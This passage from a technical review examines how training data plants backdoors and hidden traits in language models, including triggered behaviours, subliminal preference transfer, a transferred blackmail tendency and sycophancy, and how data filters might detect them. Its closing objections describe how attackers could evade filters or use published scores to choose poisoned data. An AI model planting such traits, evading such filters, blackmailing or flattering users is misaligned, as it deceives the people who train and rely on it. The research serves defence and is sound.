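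The estimate comes from a simulation, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. Spam protection could lower the real figure, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 from Souly and colleagues' result, but the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the test comments averaged about 38 words. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need many more than 250 comments.

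## Experiments in which the effect of an example depends on the other data

A sensitivity map that scores training examples one by one assumes that their effects add up. If each of a hundred examples lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, all hundred together should lower it by 10. For two groups of data, *P* and *C*, a researcher can check this with four training runs: one without either group, one with each, and one with both. The interaction between the groups is

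$$I=B(P\cup C)-B(P)-B(C)+B(\varnothing),$$

where *B*(∅) is the behavior rate without either group. If the effects add up, *I* is zero. The influence function of an example also depends on *F*, the distribution of the data around it, so a score calculated for one dataset may be wrong for another.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Testing suspicious examples by training a model on them alone can miss a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a "teacher" copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh "student" copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Fine-tuned on the combined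 lists, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The clean lists alone produced no German either, so the interaction between the two sets is 72 percentage points.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

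The table shows the same pattern in other experiments, as the percentage of answers with the planted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Planted behavior | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answering in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4B | Answering in German | 0 | 98.7 |
| Outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
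| Cheating on small tasks, Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Mislabeled digits, small image classifier | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The bird names came directly from an 1838 book, so this effect can occur without a teacher model. But the grader in that experiment was lenient. The digit classifier provides the cleanest evidence because it involves no grader and each average covers 20 training runs. Adding correctly labeled digits of other kinds, instead of clean versions of the poisoned ones, lowered its rate to 6.2 percent.

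The cheating experiment concerns a safety technique that uses an inoculation prompt, an instruction given only during training that explicitly requests an unwanted behavior. The developer hopes the model will learn to show the behavior only when given the instruction. In the poisoned examples, the system prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass a grading script, and the answers gamed the grading. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

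Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When only 20 percent (194 examples) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7 percent. Replacing four-fifths of the bad examples with good ones more than doubled the misalignment. Under the ordinary prompt the rate was only 4.5 percent, so the inoculation worked there, but the inoculation prompt had become a trigger for misalignment. A similar prompt that the model had not seen in training gave 9.5 percent. These effects are modest, and each figure averages only three runs, each measured at the point where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest.

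The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. The misalignment rate was 9.7 percent when the clean data was general instructions from Alpaca and 6.0 percent when it was school math problems. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca examples eliminated the backdoor. This may be why unrelated instructions had so little effect on the refusal backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

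### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), and the trait always accompanies both. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and *g* the part it attributes to the trigger. With *n<sub>p</sub>* poisoned and *n<sub>c</sub>* clean examples of the same task, training minimizes

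$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+n_c t^2+a t^2+c g^2.$$

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where *t* and *g* should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The task fills most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name, so a smaller change in the parameters is enough to link the trait to the task. The penalty *a* is therefore much smaller than *c*. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

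$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so only *g* affects the answer. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task, *t* | Attributed to the trigger, *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
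| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model learns the trait but associates it with number lists, where no one tests for German. Adding clean number lists rules out the lists as the explanation for the trait, which leaves only the name.

The formula also shows that scores for single examples depend on the other data. The slope of *g* with respect to the number of poisoned examples is *g*²*c*/*n<sub>p</sub>*². Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *g* from 0.032 to 0.760, which makes the slope about 570 times as large even though the poisoned examples have not changed.

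The regression is only a rough guide. It predicts that without clean data, *g* cannot exceed *a*/(*a* + *c*), or 0.03, however many poisoned examples there are. Yet Gemma reached a German rate of 74 percent in one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. For a dataset of fixed size, the regression predicts a peak near 50 percent if the clean and poisoned tasks have identical features, but the measured peak was at 30 percent. The regression also omits the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, although the student never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

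### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The number lists come from earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that have no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In an example from Anthropic's summary, a student model learns to prefer owls from number sequences written by a teacher model that prefers owls. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud's group also proved that, for such a pair, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. The same list of numbers can therefore pass a preference to one model but not another, so people can't tell whether a list is harmless just by reading it.

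In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student with a different base model. They told the teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer the Alpaca prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target or that another model rated as even slightly favorable to it. The remaining data looked like a set of short answers. After training on 20,000 of these answers from Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 percent of its answers to questions such as "Who is your favorite president?", and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74 percent. The newer Gemma-4-12B reached only 6 percent. Models trained on clean short answers scored zero.

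None of the 11 data-level defenses tested reliably stopped the attack, including rewriting every answer with a different model. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues, in contrast, found that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. The results probably differ because this version of the attack has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts it. The effect also depended on the prompts. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the model named the target more than half the time when the prompts were open-ended, but less than 20 percent of the time when they were moderately open-ended.

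Researchers disagree about whether the filtered data are free of the trait. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) suggests that the filters may miss loose associations, such as the link between London and rain. But Conmy also found traits that pass between model families after filtering. Gemma 4 31B almost always resorts to blackmail in a well-known test scenario. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 percent. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26 percent. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7 percent. A score that measures the effect of deleting these examples would be close to zero, even though replacing their answers removed most of the transferred behavior.

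A Llama model trained on 20,000 answers from a Chinese model denied about 35 percent of documented facts on sensitive Chinese topics, up from 1 percent before training. A filter found only 4 relevant examples in the training data, so filtering could remove almost nothing. Adding 660 honest answers on those topics reduced the denials to about 5 percent.

*Imprinting* (2026) reports that students learning a task from a teacher also acquired the teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm. This happened even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text and the teacher only gives feedback on it.

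### Tracing a hidden trait to the data

An example's gradient might be informative even when its content is not. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used number lists to teach three small models to prefer certain animals, and ranked the lists with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods. They then trained new models on each tenth of the ranking, which tests the scores on groups of examples.

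The ranking worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. The 30 percent of lists with the highest scores had the full effect of the dataset, and so did the top 10 percent of individual tokens. The ranking separated the data much less clearly for elephants on the same model. On OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole lists were useless for every animal except the dog. Scores for tokens were more reliable, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many lists, and averaging over a list dilutes it.

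A simpler method usually did better. Divergence tokens, the points at which teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, make up about a tenth of the data. Finding them requires several teachers with known preferences, which a developer who does not know the hidden trait will not have.

In preference training, the effect of an answer depends on the answer it is paired with. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate for OLMo-3-7B rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO, although the training data contained no examples of this behavior. In half the data, Qwen3-32B had written all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. Training on only this half gave a rate of 35 percent.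 Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same text gave 0.6 percent. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase.

Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely helped, but one number for the whole dataset, ln(*s<sub>C</sub>*/*s<sub>R</sub>*), predicted the student's sycophancy rate well. Here *s<sub>C</sub>* is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers, and *s<sub>R</sub>* is that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of teachers, this number explained 76 percent of the variance in the student's rate. For the two Qwen models, the ratio is 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels changes the logarithm to −3.1. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in ability between the teachers.

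This approach requires knowing which trait to measure. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find an unknown trait. They have the same teacher write datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the base model on each, and compare the parameter changes. A hidden trait should change the parameters by a similar amount every time, while the changes from learning skills should vary by task. Their method multiplies the average change by the inverse of its covariance across datasets, which favors directions that are consistent across them.

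Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the direction of the trait and by 2, 5 and 8 along that of a skill. The average movement is five times as large for the skill as for the trait (5 versus 1). The two movements are uncorrelated, so the method divides each average by the variance of that movement, 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill. This gives 50 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill. In tests with animal preferences, the method found the trait without any labels, and removing that direction suppressed the preference but hardly affected performance on the tasks. The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to amplify the direction in the model and see what changes. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda presented another unsupervised method, GradDiff, in *GhostBusters*. It can identify the planted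 trait in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets.

### Good answers applied in the wrong context

Acceptable examples can also cause harm without hidden signals. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 answers that were appropriate in context. Answers in one dataset recommended choosing farm animals by sex, those in another recommended keeping and sharing research data, and those in a third described risky acts such as animals jumping from cliffs. The test questions concerned fairness between men and women, the privacy of app users, and people's physical safety. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching dataset.

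| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Each dataset mainly affected its own test, so fine-tuning in general does not explain these increases. The largest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose privacy violations rose from 2.4 to 13.0 percent after training on the safety data. No model gave more than 2 percent misaligned answers on the eight questions from Betley's study, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. However, the researchers designed the training and test questions to resemble each other, and rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

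Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the privacy violations, but adding good answers from the affected domain did. A model trained only on advice to share data has no examples of when the advice doesn't apply. As with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, the effect of an example depends on the contrasting examples in the rest of the dataset, though here the contrasting examples prevent the harm.

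### Timing and chance

Small differences between training runs on the same data matter much more at some points in training than at others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took saved checkpoints of a model with 77 million parameters, changed the weights very slightly, and continued training both versions on the same text. When the change was made at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token in about 27 percent of cases 1,000 steps later. When it was made at step 4,000, the figure was 1 to 1.5 percent. The average loss differed by at most 0.06 in either case.

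These experiments changed the weights or the optimizer's memory of past gradients, not the data. But an extra document also changes the weights a little, so this sensitivity may add to the timing effect that Lee and colleagues found. Averages are more stable than individual answers. On a test of 200 everyday questions, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 answers but left accuracy at 56 percent. An influence score for a behavior's rate over many prompts should therefore be more trustworthy than one for a single answer. The difference between checkpoints was much smaller in absolute terms for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where disagreement stayed near 2 percent.

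Whether a trait grows or disappears can also depend on random choices in training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait by training them on a small initial dataset, then repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on the previous generation's answers. A superstitious optimism grew from generation to generation in some settings when the initial dataset had 24 examples, but faded almost to zero when it had 26. The researchers then repeated the runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds but keeping the first model of the series. The optimism grew in none of ten runs and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the first model as well, neither trait grew in any run.

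Selection explains some of this, because the researchers repeated runs they had picked for their growth. Ten failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. The exception was DPO that continued from the previous model each time instead of restarting from the original, where traits grew over a wide range of settings.

When a model writes the training data, the data vary with the random seed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the seed used to generate the number lists mattered much more for the transfer than the seed used in training. Repeating a training run on one dataset therefore understates the uncertainty of a map entry. Generating several datasets of the same kind and training on each is a better test.

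### Scores for examples and scores for groups

Scores for single examples can still be accurate when the data stays close to the mixture used to calculate them. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions held up when they removed a random 1 percent of the data, which leaves the proportions of different kinds of data almost unchanged. Removing every example of one kind can change what the model learns from the others, because it no longer sees the contrast between them. In the two-feature regression, the poisoned examples have almost no slope by themselves but a much larger one in the full mixture, so a developer should score them in the mixture that will train the model.

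Measuring whole groups of examples reveals effects too thinly spread to find in single examples, such as the sycophancy in OLMo's preference data. It does not show which examples to delete, and measuring each group separately still misses interactions between groups. With 20 kinds of data, testing every pair takes 190 more training runs and would still miss effects that need three kinds at once. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest first testing a suspicious dataset together with clean examples that have the same task and format but lack its distinguishing feature.

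## Trials of sensitivity scores for choosing training data

A high influence score does not show that removing an example will improve a model. The direct test is to train a model on the selected data and compare it with models trained on everything, on a random selection of the same size, and on data chosen by a method that needs less compute. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ran this comparison for refusals on Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

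### Scoring a million examples

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, gives a training example a high score if it would push the parameters in the same direction as unsafe answers would. It has five steps:

1. Run the example through Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and calculate the gradient for only the last four blocks of layers.
2. Compress each layer's gradient with fixed random matrices into a table of 32 × 32 numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
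3. Approximate the table by the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*, with 32 numbers each. This leaves 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024.
4. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from a public collection, SafeRLHF, and sort them into clusters.
5. Score the training example by its average similarity to the answers in the nearest cluster.

The similarity of two examples is the dot product of their compressed gradients,

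$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\ell}(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

where ℓ runs over the layers. Scoring all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 8 GPU-hours.

The method leaves out the inverse curvature, which can change the ranking of the examples as well as their estimated effect sizes. Reddy and colleagues argue that they need only the ranking, not accurate effect sizes. In the trials by Weckbecker and colleagues, rankings by plain gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. EK-FAC, which includes the curvature, was more consistent.

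### A test on insecure code

Reddy and colleagues first checked whether they could use gradients to link narrow training data to broad misbehavior. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on the insecure code from Betley's study and collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by similarity to those answers.

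The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If two insecure examples score 5 and 3 and two secure ones score 4 and 1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs of one insecure and one secure example, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Model that calculates the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
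|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The high AUC for Mistral comes from a model that had already been trained on the insecure code. Before that training, the scores were little better than chance or slightly worse, so a developer could not have used them to screen the code. They may still help trace the cause after a model misbehaves, but this is uncertain because training on the insecure examples changes their gradients whether or not the model becomes misaligned. A better control would be a model that learned to write insecure code without becoming misaligned.

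### SafeTulu

To make SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of Tulu 3, about 188,000 examples. They fine-tuned four models on the rest, three times each with different random seeds. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of GCG, an attack that uses a model's parameters to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
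|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22 percent, which is the relative reduction for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The rates for the other two small models fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a larger relative reduction, 40 percent, but its rate fell by only 4.7 points, and removing random examples alone lowered it by 2.0 points.

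SafeTulu also reduced the success rate of ActorBreaker by 3.0 to 6.7 points. This attack begins with harmless questions and works toward a harmful one over several turns. Capability hardly changed. With SafeTulu, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.5 percent on school math problems and 31.6 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.5 and 29.3 percent with the full dataset. Refusals of harmless requests changed little in most models, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing everything more often.

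The comparison with the judge, Qwen3-8B, is less clear. The judge rated every example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15 and 16 percent of several unrelated, harmless subsets. This pattern suggests that it found only about 5 percent of the dataset unsafe and that the rest of its 20 percent was a random draw from examples with the same score. Results for Llama-3.2-1B at other removal rates support this reading:

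| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 38.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Gradient scores | 38.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |

At 10 percent, the difference between the two methods is within the noise. With each method at its best setting, the gradient scores lead by 4.7 points, about half the gap at 20 percent. Gradient filtering no longer helps at 40 percent, presumably because it then removes many examples that support safety.

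### What the filter removed

The gradient filter removed about 40 percent of two subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, even though they were meant to make models safer. One removed example contained only an apology and a refusal, while a similar one that the filter kept also included a legal alternative. This fits the evidence that stock refusals are brittle, but a single pair of examples proves little. The filter may also have removed examples because they share topics with the unsafe answers.

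Most of the other removed examples looked harmless. In one math subset, the filter removed examples with Python error messages at 1.71 times the average rate. In another subset, it removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the average rate and problems that called for calculus at half the average rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may strengthen a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these are only correlations. Removing only the error messages and retraining would directly test the first correlation.

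### Reweighting preference data

Susceptibilities can give each training example its own weight, whereas a filter only keeps or drops examples. In *Patterning*, this method changed which of two algorithms a small network learned for checking brackets. *Patterning in Practice* applies it to a Gemma 2 9B reward model, which scores answers during preference training.

Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. A benchmark called RM-Bench measures this bias. In its easy comparisons, the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and in its hard comparisons, the worse answer is. The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They chose a target that raised the easy loss and lowered the hard loss, and calculated the weights

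$$\rho=1+\alpha\,\chi^{+}d\mu.$$

Here χ is the table of susceptibilities, *dμ* lists the desired changes, and α sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse χ<sup>+</sup> gives the smallest adjustment that would produce the desired changes according to the derivatives. Suppose there is one loss and three training pairs, with susceptibilities of 3, −1 and −2, and the desired change is −1.4. With α = 1, the weights move from 1 to 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2, and the predicted change in the loss is 3 × (−0.3) − 1 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = −1.4. About 5 percent of the actual weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

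Over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on hard comparisons but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on easy ones, and the overall score barely changed. The reward model relied less on style but did not become more accurate. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to test the result. They also consulted a second benchmark when choosing their settings, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on B200s, before any retraining. Another method, which edits the model's activations without training, raised accuracy on hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points with a different reward model.

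### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Whole documents may be too coarse a unit for filtering. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but raised perplexity by 21 percent. The researchers then kept all the documents and penalized about 2 percent of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten and left the models about as fluent.

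Token scores also worked better than whole-example scores in Weckbecker and colleagues' trials with hidden animal preferences. With EK-FAC token scores, the gap between models trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the data ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect of fine-tuning across nine combinations of model and animal. With whole-example scores, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in three of them.

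### Adding data instead of removing it

Adding good examples can change behavior more than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, which affected 9.3 percent of the documents. For the other two, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1 percent of the data. The AI systems behave badly in the text added for one model and well in the text added for the other. Each test question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

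| Pretraining data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on the aligned documents still chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. With a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9 percent and 34 percent, respectively. Adding the documents late also reduced misaligned choices. In a comparison of timing, the rate after all training was 13.2 percent with documents throughout pretraining and 15.2 percent with a tenth as many, all in the last 1 percent of pretraining.

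The effect may be narrower than these numbers suggest, because choosing between two written actions is much easier than acting well in a long task, and the synthetic documents often describe just this kind of choice. The aligned documents also lowered average capability by 2 to 4 points and did not prevent emergent misalignment during later fine-tuning. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat runs to measure chance variation, though a gap of 36 points is unlikely to be noise.

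Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of text that explains the dangers or the historical context. They also added dialogues with refusals, moral lessons, and tags that mark unsafe passages. The attack success rate of their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. But the model also refuses harmless requests, such as one to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). That paper's method, which adds reflections on safety during pretraining, lowered a pretrained model's attack success rate from 9.9 to 2.9 percent, and a variant lowered it to 1.0 percent.

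The best time to add safety data depends on how the model will generate its answers. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data but introduced them at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. Under the same sampling, starting at 20 percent gave the best results after later fine-tuning on math. With a sampling method that avoids continuations likely to contain the unsafe tag, starting immediately was best. The result for the model that saw only safe text suggests that filtering out every harmful document could make a model less safe, since it may need to know about harm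 to avoid it.

### Early exposure and later forgetting

Two models can perform about equally well after training and still differ in how much of that performance survives further fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they pretrained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music data until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music data. All the models did about equally well on music right after the music training, but those with early exposure had forgotten less of it after the chemistry training.

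Early exposure helped even when every model saw the music data exactly once. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best music performance before the chemistry training, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better performance afterward. The music datasets had 30 to 300 million tokens, so moving a whole dataset into pretraining added at most about 3 percent to the pretraining data.

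Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, in which a feature's strength is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a feature hardly grows if both are close to zero. Without early exposure to music, the features specific to music stay near zero. Music training then has to alter features that chemistry also uses, and the chemistry data later overwrite these changes. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining data and a music feature has strength β in the music task, the feature grows during pretraining when αβ passes a threshold, so a small share is enough for a strong feature. Chemistry data do not activate this feature, so they leave it unchanged.

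The experiments did not include refusals. If the explanation applies to them, early exposure should protect refusals better against fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data than against a deliberate attack, because fine-tuning on harmful requests would activate the refusal features themselves.

### The case for attribution

Matlin and colleagues argue that the main benefit of attribution is a reusable rule rather than a ranked list, which applies to only one model and one dataset. If error messages really do weaken refusals, for example, a developer can find them in any dataset with a text search instead of calculating gradients again, so the rule could save many times the work it took to find.

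They also explain that a document's past influence is a poor guide to its future use, because the model may already know well what that document taught it, while other documents become useful only after the model has learned the basics. They propose testing attribution-based rules on new data against methods that need less compute, with the same total budget for each, including the compute spent on finding the rule. They say their position fails if the rules do not outperform these methods.

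SafeTulu meets part of this standard. Its scores take little compute and outperform a judge model with about 13 times as many parameters as the scoring model. But Reddy and colleagues did not derive a rule from the scores and test it on another dataset. The largest improvement in any of these trials, from 45 to 9 percent, came from adding documents on a relevant topic, without attribution. Attribution is probably most useful when harmful examples look ordinary and nobody knows which topic to add or remove.

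### Objections and replies

Scores calculated on one model may be wrong for another. In the insecure-code test with Mistral's harmful answers, the fine-tuned Qwen model wrongly ranked secure code above insecure code about three times out of four. The weights from *Patterning in Practice* improved accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. SafeTulu's scores, however, came from a small Qwen model and also helped Llama and Olmo. Whether scores transfer therefore seems to depend on the behavior as well as the model. A developer can check this with one retraining run on a small model from the target family before filtering data for a large one.

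Changing the data for one behavior can also shift another. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that single training pairs often act on several internal features at once, sometimes mainly on unintended ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, after the training data was reweighted, the reward model's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on easy comparisons that test whether it scores a good answer above an unnecessary refusal. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of a much longer answer. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, partly because it penalized length. Resetting their weights to 1 undid about two-thirds of the loss and kept the improvement on hard comparisons.

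This supports the reply that developers can measure side effects and trace them to the data. A more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of task, also avoided nearly all the damage. But it gained less on hard comparisons and reduced accuracy on the second benchmark by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Matlin and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance for every behavior that matters, so that a gain in one cannot offset an unacceptable loss in another, but these limits protect only the behaviors that someone thought to measure.

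An attacker who knows how a filter works can write examples that it will miss. Reddy and colleagues did not test their filter against such an attacker, and they used only one set of unsafe answers as the target. A filter aimed at those answers would be unlikely to catch a hidden preference for a politician. Developers can keep their target answers secret and combine gradient scores with a content filter, so that a planted example has to pass both. Secrecy helps less if scores transfer well between models, because the attacker can then estimate them with a public model. Certificates from voting ensembles hold no matter what the attacker knows, but they require training many separate models.

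A published sensitivity map could also help attackers choose their data. When Kowal and colleagues trained models on only the 10 to 20 percent of examples with the highest scores, the models could become much more malicious than those trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, the malice score rose from about 1 percent to roughly 10 percent. Infusion presents its edits to training documents as a poisoning attack.

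One reply is that attackers have easier options. Anyone who can fine-tune a model freely can remove most of its refusals with a few openly harmful examples, without using sensitivity scores. This reply is weaker for commercial services that screen customers' files, because an attacker could use a list of harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals to get past the screening. Developers could publish results for broad kinds of data and keep the rankings of single examples private. It is too late to do this for Tulu 3, because the original dataset and SafeTulu are both public, so anyone can compare them and list the examples that the filter removed.
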